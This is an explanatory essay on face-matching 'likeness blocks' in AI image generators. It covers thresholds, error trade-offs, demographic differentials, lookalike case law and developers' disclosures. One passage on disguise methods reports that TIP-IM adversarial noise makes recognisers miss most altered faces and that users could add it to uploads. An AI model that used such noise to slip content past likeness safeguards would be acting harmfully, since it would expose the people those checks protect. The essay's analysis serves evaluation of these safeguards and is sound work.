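# Face-match thresholds, lookalikes and demographic error differences in blocking AI images of real people

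## What is a likeness block, and what counts as a mistake?

Companies that run AI image and video generators often try to stop them from depicting real people. A likeness block is a check that stops a generated image or video because it appears to show a protected person, meaning someone the company doesn't want depicted, such as a head of state, a film star or a user who has enrolled her own face. One way to build this check is with face recognition, the technology that phones and border gates use to test whether two photographs show the same person. The software compares each generated face with stored faces of protected people and withholds the output if the two are similar enough.

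Suppose a user asks for a studio portrait of an invented woman in her mid-thirties with fair hair and a slight smile, and names nobody in the prompt. The generator makes the picture, but the system withholds it because the face came out close to that of a well-known actress. The face is a lookalike, a real or invented face that resembles a particular other person without being that person. To the user this looks like a malfunction, but the actress might say the safeguard worked, since anyone could have posted the portrait as a photograph of her. To decide between these views, we need to know how the matching works and what it means for a picture to show a person who never posed for it.

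### How a face-matching block works

Once the generator has finished an image, a face detector looks for faces in it. If it finds none, there is nothing to compare, so the image passes this check even if other details make the person recognisable.

The software then crops and aligns each face. *FaceKit* (2026) is a toolkit for rare-disease research that includes a test of whether synthetic faces reproduce real patients. Its cropping and alignment method would work equally well in a likeness block. It detects faces with a program called InsightFace, locates five key points on each one, and uses them to rotate, scale and shift the face onto a square of 112 by 112 pixels. Most of the clothing and setting fall outside that square.

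Next, a neural network turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial face-recognition software, stresses that such a network has no built-in representation of any particular person. Developers train it on photographs labelled by identity, then use it to produce embeddings of other faces, usually of people who were not in the training data. A company can therefore protect a new person without retraining the network. It runs that person's photographs through the network and stores the resulting embeddings, also called templates, in a reference gallery.

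Comparing two embeddings gives a similarity score, a number for how close they are. A common choice is cosine similarity. For embeddings *a* and *b*,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lies near 0 when they have little in common. (*FaceKit* uses cosine distance, which is one minus this number, so there a small value means a close resemblance.) The system scores the new face *x* against every template *g*₁ to *g*ₙ in the gallery and applies a match threshold *T*, the score at or above which it treats two faces as the same person:

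block if max *s*(*x*, *g*ᵢ) ≥ *T*; otherwise release.

Anyone who runs a likeness block has to choose the threshold, *T*. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) studies how many pictures of a person a text-to-image model must be trained on before it can imitate them. The researchers needed a threshold to decide which training images showed whom, so they scored hand-checked photographs of the same people and of different people. Any value between 0.36 and 0.56 separated the two sets, and they used the midpoint, 0.46. A likeness block using that threshold would withhold an invented portrait that scored 0.48 against the actress and release one that scored 0.44, even if viewers thought both looked equally like her.

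These numbers cannot be compared directly between systems. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide to its current test results, explains that developers choose their own scales, some running from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. It adds that a score is not a probability of a match. A score of 0.48 therefore does not mean a 48% chance that the picture shows the actress.

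Of the uses of face recognition that Grother and colleagues describe, the most similar to a likeness block is a casino checking visitors against a list of banned gamblers. The casino expects most faces to match nobody on the list. In police investigations, the software instead returns a fixed number of the most similar candidates, and a person reviews them. An image generator that responds in seconds has little time for human review, so whether it blocks an image usually depends on the threshold alone.

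### Checks that work differently

A name filter checks the prompt, so it can refuse a request for the actress by name before any image is generated, but a request for an invented woman contains no name to detect. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, imagine an extreme case in which the one-word prompt "person" produces a defamatory picture of somebody famous. Prompt filtering helps when the user's wording reveals a bad purpose. For accidental likenesses, they suggest intervening earlier, for instance by filtering the training data.

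An upload check applies when the user supplies a photograph and asks for an edit. The likeness comes from the photograph, so the model needs no prior knowledge of the person, and the company can inspect the face before generation starts. The check may well use the same matching steps, but its input is a real photograph, which is what developers built face recognition for.

A multimodal model, which takes in both images and text, can also rate likeness. *SimAC* (2023), a paper on protecting people's photographs from AI imitation, gave OpenAI's GPT-4V a grid of four faces and asked it to score from 0 to 10 how closely three of them resembled the first, based on facial features, expressions and skin texture. The prompt also required the scores to differ from one another, so a 7 in one grid may not mean the same as a 7 in another. Bariach and colleagues suggest using such a model more broadly,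 to describe the whole scene so that a filter can act on the description. The description would include details such as a costume, podium or caption, which a face crop leaves out. NIST's measurements would not cover this kind of check, because they concern embeddings and thresholds.

A company can run several of these checks at once, and a user whose request is refused may be unable to tell which check caused the refusal.

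### The two errors

A likeness block makes a mistake when it stops an image that depicts no protected person (a wrong block) or lets through an image of someone it should have protected (a missed depiction). Both mistakes have counterparts in face-recognition testing, where the tester knows in advance who is in each photograph.

Testers use mated pairs, which are two images of the same person, and impostor pairs, which are two images of different people. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that score at or above the threshold. In a false match, the software mistakes two people for one, which causes a wrong block. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated pairs that score below the threshold. Here the software fails to detect that both images show the same person, so it misses a depiction. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR.

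FMR and FNMR correspond only loosely to wrongful blocks and missed depictions. FMR is measured over pairs of faces, whereas a likeness block compares each picture with a whole gallery, and one false match anywhere in the gallery is enough to stop the picture. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is closer to what a user experiences. It is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that still return at least one match. FNMR covers only faces that the software has found and scored. If a protected person's face is turned away, the block can miss the depiction without the software producing a score.

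Any of these error rates can differ between groups defined by age, sex, race or region of birth, and such a difference is called a demographic differential. Operators seldom adjust for it because, as NIST explains, a system usually has no way to reset its threshold according to who is in the picture. Companies that run image generators have published almost no error rates for likeness matching by demographic group. The detailed figures come from photographs of real people, so applying them to generated faces is an inference.

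Those figures are hard to apply to generated portraits for a more fundamental reason. In a test on photographs, the right answer depends on who was photographed, but a generated portrait isn't a photograph of anyone.

### When does a picture depict a real person?

Whether a picture depicts a real person can be judged in three ways. The first is by what the user requested, so a picture depicts an actress if the user asked for her but not if the user asked for an invented woman. The second is by what viewers see. Bariach and colleagues reviewed more than a century of disputes over likeness and concluded that likeness is settled by a consensus of viewers, not by any single objective trait. They define a likeness as a depiction that "sufficiently identifies a person" and is likely to leave viewers unsure whether it represents that person. A face-matching block uses the third way, treating a picture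 as depicting anyone whose embedding is close to the picture's.

For intimate images, whether a picture sufficiently resembles a real person can decide whether anyone committed a crime. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examines the law of England and Wales and of the United States on sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent. When the subject is an adult, these laws apply only if she is real and identifiable. Existing guidance does not specify how similar the picture must be to her, which features count, or whether an automated tool has to reach the same decision as a human investigator.

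Embedding distance is easy to compute and repeatable, but it is poor evidence by itself. Mai and colleagues discuss work by Hatef Otroshi Shahreza and Sébastien Marcel, who used a similarity threshold to link synthetic faces to real faces in the training data and then had people review the matches. Some of the matched images contained no visible face, and reviewers disputed the resemblance in other pairs. Chaewon Kang and colleagues also found in an experiment that human judgments of identity diverge from computed similarity, although they altered the faces with older techniques than today's generators use.

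The three answers can differ for the same picture. If a user types the name of a little-known politician and the model was trained on few photographs of him, it may draw a generic man in a suit. The user meant to depict the politician, but no viewer would recognise him and no template would match. A cartoon of a boxer may be unmistakable to viewers and still score low in a network trained on photographs. One man sued the rapper Cardi B over an album cover that put his back tattoos on a model whose face was not visible. A face detector would have found nothing of him to compare. In the invented portrait from the start of this section, the embedding is close, but the user did not intend a likeness, and viewers might well disagree about whether it is one.

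### The lookalike in *Onassis v. Christian Dior*

Judges faced this problem with human lookalikes long before image generators existed. In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), Judge Edward Greenfield of New York ruled on a magazine advertisement that showed a wedding among fictional socialites. The advertisers wanted Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis as a guest but knew she would almost certainly refuse, so they hired Barbara Reynolds, a congressman's appointments secretary, through Ron Smith Celebrity Look-Alikes. Reynolds appeared just behind two real celebrities, with her hair and accessories chosen to make her look like Onassis.

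Onassis sued under a state law that forbids using a living person's "name, portrait or picture" in advertising without written consent. The defendants replied that the law did not cover a picture of somebody else. Greenfield held that a portrait includes "the close and purposeful resemblance to reality", and that small differences between the two women did not matter, since "it is the over-all impression being made that counts". Otherwise, an advertiser turned down by a celebrity could hire a double. Reynolds protested that nobody could stop her from using her own face. The injunction barred her from posing as Onassis in commercial advertisements but allowed her to trade on the resemblance at parties, on television and in drama.

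A federal judge was less sure a year later. In *Allen v. National Video, Inc.*, Motley (1985) considered a video-rental advertisement in which a Woody Allen lookalike leaned on a counter beside cassettes of Allen's films. She called the question of when one person's face becomes another's "almost metaphysical". Her test was whether most people who could identify a real photograph of Allen would be likely to think this was his picture. She declined to rule as a matter of law that they would, partly because the lookalike had a wider face and larger eyebrows. Allen won instead under a federal statute against misleading advertising, because consumers were likely to think he had some involvement with the shop. The same lookalike later appeared in a clothing advertisement with a small disclaimer under the photograph. In *Allen v. Men's World Outlet, Inc.*, Motley (1988) again left open whether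 the photograph was a portrait of Allen and found for him on the misleading advertising claim.

A block on a lookalike is therefore not automatically an error. A user who asks a generator for "a woman who could pass for" the actress, in order to sell perfume, is doing what Dior's advertisers did through an agency. But the rulings depended on the commercial purpose, the lack of consent and the staging, none of which an embedding contains. They also concerned deliberate resemblance, so they give much less support for blocking a face that came out like the actress by chance. The case for calling a block wrong is strongest when the resemblance is accidental.

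### Correct matches that the system should release

A system can also block an image that the person shown has authorised. For example, a user who has enrolled her own face might be refused a picture of herself on a mountain, or a studio with an actor's signed licence might be unable to generate him. In both cases the matcher correctly identified a protected person, but the system should have allowed the image. These are blocked authorised depictions, and a developer who counted them as wrong blocks would overstate how often its software confuses one person with another.

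Blocks on authorised pictures also need a different remedy from blocks on lookalikes. Raising the threshold lets some lookalikes through, but an authorised picture of the actor scores about as high as an unauthorised one, so a threshold that allowed the first would allow the second too. The operator needs a record, attached to the gallery entry, of who may generate this face and for what purpose. That record would have to cover more than commercial licences. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026), a philosophical paper on people's authority over their own image, argues that the right of publicity, which mainly covers commercial use, cannot account for people's interest in non-commercial uses of their likeness.

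If Onassis were in the reference gallery and Barbara Reynolds asked for a birthday card with her own face on it, a refusal would be a wrong block. If Onassis asked for a card with her own face on it, a refusal would be a blocked authorised depiction. The two pictures might get nearly the same similarity score.

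## What do developers disclose about how they block real people?

Whether Reynolds would get her birthday card today depends on which checks a company runs, and companies describe their checks only in outline. They do so mostly in customer help pages and in system cards, the reports that a developer publishes with a new model to explain its risks and safeguards. OpenAI and Google both say they try to block some pictures of real people, but neither discloses whether its software compares face embeddings with a reference gallery or recognises people in some other way. This matters because error rates from face-recognition tests apply to these products only if the products use face recognition.

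### DALL·E 3 and its public-figure classifier

In 2023 OpenAI tested an early version of its image model DALL·E 3 with a small group of users. Among the results of more than 100,000 requests, it found about 3,500 images of public figures, some from prompts that named no one. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives "a famous pop-star" as an example of a prompt that could produce a real person. ChatGPT removed names from prompts before passing them to the model, changing "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" to "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii", but the early model still sometimes produced a public figure.

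OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT refuse more requests, lengthening the list of blocked names and adding a classifier that checks each finished image and removes it if it shows a public figure. In the first of two tests of the whole system, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts asking for public figures. A classifier found the images with faces, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images named the people in them, and human reviewers checked the names. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the early system's images and in none of the launch version's.

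The second test used 500 prompts from the user trial that OpenAI knew were likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% produced an image of a public figure. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image component refused 29.0%, and the remaining 36.5%, approximately, produced images without public figures.

The 0.7% is the share of all prompts that led to a public-figure image the safeguards missed. OpenAI doesn't report how many public-figure images the model drew before any filtering, so we can't calculate what share of them got through. It also doesn't report how many of the refusals, which together cover 62.8% of the prompts, were mistakes. Some mistakes seem likely, since OpenAI notes that these prompts asked for public figures less explicitly than the synthetic ones did. The results don't distinguish refused prompts that would have produced a public figure from those that would have produced an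 invented face. The 29.0% can't be used as a rate for the classifier alone, because OpenAI mentions the classifier only as one example of what stopped images at that stage.

In the same card, OpenAI discloses more about its filter for sexually suggestive images than about its public-figure classifier, for which it publishes neither a design nor a false-alarm rate. It says the suggestive-image filter uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and describes how it cleaned the training data. On one benchmark, the finished filter caught 88.1% of suggestive images and wrongly flagged 10.4% of acceptable ones, down from 22.3% for the first version.

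### Sora's likeness filter and its age check

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), published for the company's video generator, lists "potential misuse of likeness" among the targets of its output classifiers. It also describes a separate filter for prompts meant to show individuals in harmful or misleading ways, but gives no error rates for either. It does report results for a filter for deceptive election content, which caught 98.23% of violations in about 500 synthetic prompts. Of what that filter flagged, 88.80% was a real violation.

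The card does mention racial bias, but in a different check, a classifier that predicts whether a person is under 18. OpenAI built it so that Sora could refuse to animate uploaded pictures of children. In a test, the classifier mistook 36 of 1,370 realistic adults for children, or 2.6%. (OpenAI prints an accuracy of 99.28% for this group, but the counts give 97.37%, the figure printed for fictitious adults. OpenAI seems to have swapped the two.) OpenAI acknowledges that age-prediction models can be racially biased and may systematically underestimate the age of people from certain groups, but it does not break down the 36 mistakes by race.

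Unlike a likeness block, an age check doesn't depend on who the person is. But it can still wrongly refuse an adult who uploads her own photograph if the software misjudges her age from her face, and the published figures don't show whether this happens more often to some groups than others.

### From a ban to an opt-out list

OpenAI loosened its rules on depicting public figures in March 2025, when it launched a new image generator inside GPT-4o. With DALL·E, it had tried to prevent any image of a public figure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) allows users to generate images of adult public figures, within limits on content such as violence and erotica, and lets public figures opt out. OpenAI still sought to block photorealistic images of public figures who are minors. Jang (2025), the company's head of model behaviour, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI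 capabilities* that OpenAI did not want to decide who was "important enough" to protect, so it would let anyone its models could depict choose for themselves.

A company could enforce an opt-out list by matching names or by matching faces. Matching names would miss the unrequested famous faces that DALL·E 3 produced, while matching faces would also block lookalikes. OpenAI does not disclose which method it uses or how many people have opted out.

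This addendum does include figures on excessive refusals. With all policies combined, the full set of safeguards refused 14.4% of the requests that OpenAI's policies allowed in difficult conversations written by human testers, and 0.7% on prompts meant to reflect ordinary use. Because the rate differed about twentyfold between the two sets of prompts, a single figure for likeness would mean little without a description of the prompts used. OpenAI gives separate results for erotic content, for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, and for instructions for illicit activities, but none for public figures.

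OpenAI also sorted the people in its generated images by gender, race and skin tone to see how varied they were. The addendum doesn't report a similar sorting of the images that OpenAI's safeguards withheld, which would be a first step toward a demographic breakdown.

### Sora 2, now discontinued

OpenAI returned to a broad ban for its next video model. According to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI did not support making videos of public figures from text, and it blocked videos of real people in general unless they had consented through "cameo", a feature that let users enrol their own likeness and control its use. Applying this rule perfectly would require software to tell real strangers from invented people, and a gallery of enrolled users would not be enough to do this. OpenAI writes that its classifiers and a "reasoning monitor" checked prompts, video frames, audio transcripts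 and scene descriptions, but it does not explain how these systems established that a person was real.

Only one row of the card's results concerns videos that use someone's likeness, and it covers only sexual content. The safeguards stopped 98.40% of unsafe videos and let through 97.60% of acceptable ones, so they missed 1.60% and wrongly blocked 2.40%. These rates don't show how well the safeguards match identities, because the videos were unsafe for being sexual, and a filter could stop nearly all of them by detecting nudity without identifying anyone. Measuring identity matching would require testing harmless scenes, some with a protected person and some with an invented one, and OpenAI reports no such test.

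OpenAI tightened its rules soon after launch. Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* describes new restrictions that followed objections led by the actor Bryan Cranston, and a block on Martin Luther King's likeness. In *Creating with Sora safely* (March 2026), OpenAI promised "measures to block depictions of public figures" who had not enrolled, but again did not name the measures.

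The Sora 2 figures describe a product that no longer operates. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April 2026 as the end of the app and website, and 24 September 2026 as the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model. There may be a successor, since The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company wants to bring Sora back.

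### The monitor in ChatGPT Images

OpenAI's more recent documents concern ChatGPT Images, which makes still pictures. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (8 September 2026) describes a system in which a language model first checks the request and can refuse it. A multimodal "safety reasoning model" then checks the prompt and any uploaded images, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI says this model is trained to reason about content policies and the intent behind a prompt.

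Such a monitor might recognise a famous face because it learned that face in training, much as GPT-4 put names to faces in the DALL·E 3 test. It would then need no reference gallery or match threshold. OpenAI could also run a separate face matcher and pass its result to the monitor. OpenAI mentions neither arrangement in the card and doesn't refer to face embeddings, so we can conclude only that it blocks some images of real people by a method it hasn't described.

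The previous version's card, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), gives more detail about where the safeguards work. In testing, prompts designed to break the rules produced 3,112 images, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them violated policy. The check on images caught 87.3% of these violations and the check on prompts caught 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1%, missing 27 images. The combined figure was lower, at 87.5%, in "thinking" mode, where the model reasons and can search the web before it draws, though the model also produced fewer violating images to begin with. All these figures combine violence, sexual content and every other policy.

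For version 2.5, OpenAI instead reports how often users were shown an unsafe image after a prompt designed to break the rules. The rate was 1.09% for the Sunburst model and 1.41% for the Flare model, compared with 1.64% for version 2.0. OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in the category "Other", along with religious satire, attempts to trick the safeguards and several other things. The rates for that category were 1.64% for Sunburst and 1.53% for Flare, but OpenAI does not show how much of either came from depictions of real people.

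Neither of the 2026 cards includes a rate for excessive refusals, although OpenAI published one for GPT-4o images and another for Sora 2 in 2025. The tests could not easily have produced one, because every prompt was an attempt to get a forbidden image. The version 2.5 results also count any blocked prompt as an unsafe image stopped, even if the model would have drawn a harmless, invented person.

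### Google's celebrity filter

Google gives its business customers a code that indicates why a request failed, which OpenAI's cards do not provide. Google Cloud's documentation for image generation on Vertex AI, its developer platform, lists a "Celebrity" safety category that covers photorealistic representations of celebrities. Code 29310472 means that the filter blocked the prompt, and code 15236754 means that it blocked the output image. Developers could use these codes to count how often each kind of block occurred, but not to tell which blocks were mistakes. Google publishes no error rates, and it doesn't define a celebrity or explain how the filter detects one.

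The error codes do not always show whether the filter blocked an input or an output. For example, Google Cloud's documentation for its video model Veo includes a sample error message that uses 15236754, the code for output images, for an image that the user supplied. The same page mentions an allowlist of approved projects, which suggests that Google can lift the filter for particular customers.

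Two posts on Google's developer forums show how the filter looks to developers using it, though these anecdotes can't establish how common such blocks are. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, the developer mkcoder quotes a request to the image model Imagen 3 for a close-up of "John Smith's determined face", with short brown hair and a sharp suit. Google's system refused and returned code 29310472, with a message that the filters had removed all the images. That wording suggests a check on outputs, but Google's table assigns the code to the prompt. Most likely, the name triggered a text filter and no faces were compared. A reply on the forum suggested removing the name, but also speculated that "determined" or "sharp suit" might be to blame.

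Another developer in that discussion could get a picture of a dog in a park but not of a man walking the dog. The error message was about a general restriction on generating people, not about resemblance to anyone.

In the other post, *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, Xerost was building a service to make short videos of an artist and reported having a signed licence from the artist and the artist's agency. An upload check rejected the artist's reference photograph before the system generated anything, with a message about "certain prominent individuals" and no code. If the licence was as described, the software recognised the right person but blocked an authorised depiction. Xerost asked whether Google had any procedure for verifying a licence, and the reply in the thread referred the question to a sales representative or another forum.

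### YouTube matches enrolled faces

YouTube, which Google owns, describes a system much closer to the face-matching block explained earlier. Its likeness detection tool searches newly uploaded videos for the faces of people who have enrolled. According to YouTube's help page, each person enrolls by providing a government identity document and a short video of their face. The company makes templates from that video and from the person's appearances in their own uploads, then compares them with the faces it finds in other people's videos. It discards the data on faces that match nobody enrolled. The stored templates amount to a reference gallery of people who chose to enroll. YouTube doesn't publish its match threshold.

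According to the help page, the enrolled person reviews a list of matched videos and decides whether to request removal, make a copyright claim or leave each video up. YouTube then decides whether to grant any removal request. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*, which announced a trial with officials, journalists and political candidates, warned that "detection does not guarantee removal", because the company protects parody and satire. A false match under this procedure takes a little of the enrolled person's time, whereas a false match in an image generator that blocks automatically prevents the user from getting the picture.

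Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reported in August that a likeness claim on YouTube can now block a video and that the uploader can dispute it. A mistaken claim therefore also harms the person who made the video. YouTube has been widening its likeness detection tool. It added voice matching, which is meant to make matches more accurate (Macdonald 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*), and in December it opened enrolment to every signed-in user, with or without a channel (Gangwar 2026, *YouTube’s likeness detection is coming to the mobile app*). TikTok is testing a similar tool for finding and reporting AI likenesses (Priyadarshini 2026, *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*).

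YouTube acknowledges that its tool can miss AI-generated videos of an enrolled person and can flag real footage of her, such as a clip from her own channel that someone else uploaded, but it gives no error rates. When the tool flags real footage of her, the face match is correct, and the error is treating the video as altered. A likeness block on a generator's finished images doesn't have that problem, because the generator made all of them. But matching is harder there, because many of the faces it checks don't belong to any real person.

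The table sets out which error figures each company has published for its checks on likeness.

| Product | Missed depictions | Wrong blocks | Breakdown by demographic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, 2023 (OpenAI) | 0.7% of 500 adversarial prompts produced a public figure | None | None |
| Sora, 2024 (OpenAI) | None | None | None; possible racial bias acknowledged in the age check |
| GPT-4o images, 2025 (OpenAI) | None specific to likeness | None specific to likeness; refusal rates overall and for three other policy areas | None |
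| Sora 2, 2025, discontinued (OpenAI) | Only for sexual content using a likeness | Only for sexual content using a likeness | None |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, 2026 (OpenAI) | Only within a mixed "Other" category | None | None |
| Vertex AI "Celebrity" filter (Google Cloud) | None | None | None |
| YouTube likeness detection (YouTube) | Acknowledged, no rate | Flags on real footage acknowledged, no rate | None |

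## How does a match threshold trade missed depictions against wrong blocks?

OpenAI and Google publish no match thresholds, but researchers have published thresholds and error rates for openly available face-recognition models. These figures show how missed depictions trade off against wrong blocks in any system that compares embeddings.

### Two sets of scores

Cosine similarity gives every pair of faces a score between −1 and 1. Scores for impostor pairs (different people) cluster near zero, while scores for mated pairs (the same person) cluster higher. In *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, Apila (2026) ran a small recognition model, EdgeFace, on two collections of real photographs. Impostor pairs averaged 0.015 in both. Mated pairs averaged 0.876 in Color FERET, a set of frontal portraits taken under controlled conditions, but only 0.692 in CFPW,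 where expression and lighting vary more and the impostor and mated scores overlap.

A threshold *t* cuts through both humps. For a score *s*,

FMR(*t*) = P(*s* ≥ *t* | impostor pair)

FNMR(*t*) = P(*s* < *t* | mated pair).

The false match rate is the part of the impostor hump above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the part of the mated hump below it, so raising *t* lowers the first and raises the second. If the humps don't touch, as with the hand-checked photographs in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, a threshold in the gap between them produces no errors. Larger and more varied collections usually have no such gap.

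Plotting FNMR against FMR for every threshold gives the error trade-off curve. A company that changes only its threshold moves along this curve. To reduce both error rates, it needs a recogniser with a better curve.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AIFR*, give an example of both kinds of change. They used an image model to put makeup on photographs of faces, then compared the results with ordinary photographs of the same people using ArcFace, a widely used recogniser. At a threshold of 0.216, set to give an FMR of 1 in 1,000, ArcFace failed to match 24.5% of mated pairs. At 0.303, set for 1 in 10,000, it failed on 43.3%. The tenfold cut in false matches therefore added about 19 misses per hundred mated pairs. Dai and colleagues then inserted a small module into ArcFace, trained to undo the effect of makeup on the embedding. At the same two thresholds, the misses fell to 6.3% and 11.9%,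 while the impostor scores hardly changed.

### A threshold is a quantile of impostor scores

Testers commonly set the threshold from impostor scores alone. They choose an acceptable FMR, *r*, and score a large number of impostor pairs. The threshold is the (1 − *r*) quantile of those scores, so only a share *r* of the pairs reaches it.

In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared methods for disguising faces in photographs. They used 3 million impostor pairs to set thresholds for the combined scores of three recognisers: 0.172 for a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100, 0.247 for 1 in 1,000 and 0.316 for 1 in 10,000.

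Suppose a likeness block uses the same software, and the invented portrait of a fair-haired woman scores 0.28 against the actress's reference photograph. The system blocks the portrait at the first two settings and releases it at the third. In the test, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers scored at least this high. The score alone doesn't give the probability that the portrait depicts the actress, because that also depends on how many users are trying to depict her.

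Thresholds for very low false match rates (FMRs) are hard to set accurately because they depend on a few extreme scores. Of Wei and colleagues' 3 million pairs, about 300 score above the threshold for an FMR of 1 in 10,000, and only three would score above a threshold for 1 in a million.

The quantile also doesn't measure misses. Wei and colleagues measured those separately by checking whether the software could still match each disguised photograph with its original. After the Chameleon method altered the photographs, the software missed 18.8%, 27.0% and 35.1% of them at the three thresholds. After TIP-IM, which adds noise that misleads recognition models, it missed 85.6%, 93.0% and 96.7%. Lowering the threshold catches few more of the TIP-IM photographs, even though Wei and colleagues note that people can still plainly recognise the altered faces. A user could add such noise to a photograph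 before uploading it, but not to a generated picture before the likeness block checks it.

### Choosing a threshold by its costs

To choose a point on the curve, a company has to decide how bad each error is. Let *p* be the share of generated images that depict a protected person, *C*ₘ the cost of missing one, and *C*ᵦ the cost of a wrong block. The expected cost per image is

cost(*t*) = *p* · *C*ₘ · FNMR(*t*) + (1 − *p*) · *C*ᵦ · FMR(*t*),

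and the best threshold is the one that makes this sum smallest. (This version assumes that the system compares each image with a single reference face. A larger gallery gives each image more chances of a false match.)

The same rule can be written for a single picture. Let *f*ₘ(*s*) and *f*ᵢ(*s*) be how common the score *s* is among mated pairs and among impostor pairs. The system should block the picture if

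*f*ₘ(*s*) / *f*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ (1 − *p*) · *C*ᵦ / (*p* · *C*ₘ).

The left side is the strength of the evidence that the picture shows the protected person, and the right side is the strength required. Higher scores normally mean stronger evidence, so the rule is equivalent to a single threshold on the score.

This hypothetical example uses one million ordinary portraits and one million sexual images. Among the portraits, 1 in 1,000 depicts a protected person, and missing one does about as much harm as a wrong block because the picture is innocuous. Among the sexual images, 1 in 20 depicts a protected person, and a miss does 100 times as much harm as a wrong block. These shares and harm ratios are invented, but the miss rates below are the ones Dai and colleagues measured for plain ArcFace on makeup portraits, and the false match rates are the ones they set the thresholds for. The last column counts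 each wrong block as one unit of harm.

| Images (one million of each) | Threshold | Missed depictions | Wrong blocks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary portraits | 0.216 | 245 | 999 | 1,244 |
| Ordinary portraits | 0.303 | 433 | 100 | 533 |
| Sexual images | 0.216 | 12,265 | 950 | 1,227,450 |
| Sexual images | 0.303 | 21,625 | 95 | 2,162,595 |

The higher threshold is better for the portraits and the lower one for the sexual images. Under these assumptions, the system should block a portrait only if its score is at least 999 times as common among mated pairs as among impostor pairs. It should block a sexual image even if its score is five times as common among impostor pairs as among mated pairs. If misses are harmful enough, the rule is to block every face, which amounts to banning realistic sexual images of anyone and doesn't require face matching.

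The result for portraits is easily changed by how much harm a miss does relative to a wrong block, and just as easily by the share of portraits that depict a protected person. If that share is 1 in 1,000, the lower threshold is better once a miss does more harm than about five wrong blocks. In OpenAI's early trial of DALL·E 3, less than 2.5% of the first 100,000 or so requests produced images of public figures. If 2.5% of ordinary portraits depicted a protected person, the lower threshold would be better even if a miss and a wrong block were equally harmful. Companies can estimate this share from their own traffic, but outsiders mostly can't.

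The harms are harder to estimate, partly because they fall on different people. A wrong block mostly harms the user, who can often generate another picture, while a miss mostly harms the person depicted. A company that counted only complaints from its own customers would set the threshold too high.

Thresholds from security applications reflect a different balance of harms. Apila cites a European Union target of a false non-match rate below 1% at a false match rate of 0.05% for the central face-matching service of the Entry/Exit System, which registers travellers at the border. There, a false match can admit someone with another person's passport, while a false non-match delays an honest traveller, so a high threshold is cautious. In a likeness block, a high threshold lets more depictions through, so a developer who copied a border-control setting to be strict would get a more permissive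 block.

A company can use different match thresholds for different kinds of images. If it already runs a classifier for sexual content, it could use the result to choose the threshold, and so accept more wrong blocks only where missing a depiction would do the most harm.

### Why a threshold doesn't transfer

A threshold is a quantile of a particular set of scores, so it gives the intended FMR only for images that produce similar scores. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, checked four thresholds, one per recognition model, that facial privacy researchers had taken from earlier papers. Each was meant to give an FMR of 1%. On 500 portraits, which yield 124,750 pairs, the thresholds gave FMRs of 0.79% to 2.04% when the software aligned and cropped each face before comparing it, and 2.32% to 5.36% when it used the whole photograph.

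Parlayıcı and colleagues explain that whole photographs of different people share background and framing, which makes their embeddings more alike. For the model MobileFace, the inherited threshold was 0.302, but a 1% false match rate (FMR) required 0.288 on aligned crops and 0.402 on whole images. The portraits had no identity labels, so some pairs treated as different people might have shown the same person. The researchers therefore repeated the test on a set with one photograph per labelled person and found FMRs of 0.5% to 2.0% on crops and 1.5% to 8.9% on whole images.

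Most likeness blocks that use face recognition presumably crop faces properly. But if a company changed its cropping and left the threshold alone, its false match rate could rise several times over, even with the same recogniser. In the measurements, MobileFace's false match rate differed almost sevenfold between the two kinds of input.

The threshold also depends on which photographs are used to set it, even when they are cropped identically. For an FMR of 1 in 10,000, Dai and colleagues got an ArcFace threshold of 0.303 from one collection of faces and 0.254 from another. A portrait scoring 0.28 would be blocked under the second threshold but not the first, although both have the same nominal error rate. Fine-tuning ArcFace on stylised faces also raised the 0.254 threshold to 0.409. An FMR measured on a mixed collection is an average, so it can hide higher rates for some demographic groups.

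A company that makes image generators might try to solve the problem by calibrating on synthetic faces, which it can produce in any quantity. Apila tested this idea for border control, where privacy law often makes real photographs hard to obtain. He scored 100 million impostor pairs (images of two different people) from each of two synthetic collections, FLUXSyn-ID and Syn-Multi-PIE, which have several images per person. Different synthetic people resembled one another more than different real people did, with average scores of 0.107 in FLUXSyn-ID and 0.199 in Syn-Multi-PIE, compared with 0.015 in the real photographs.

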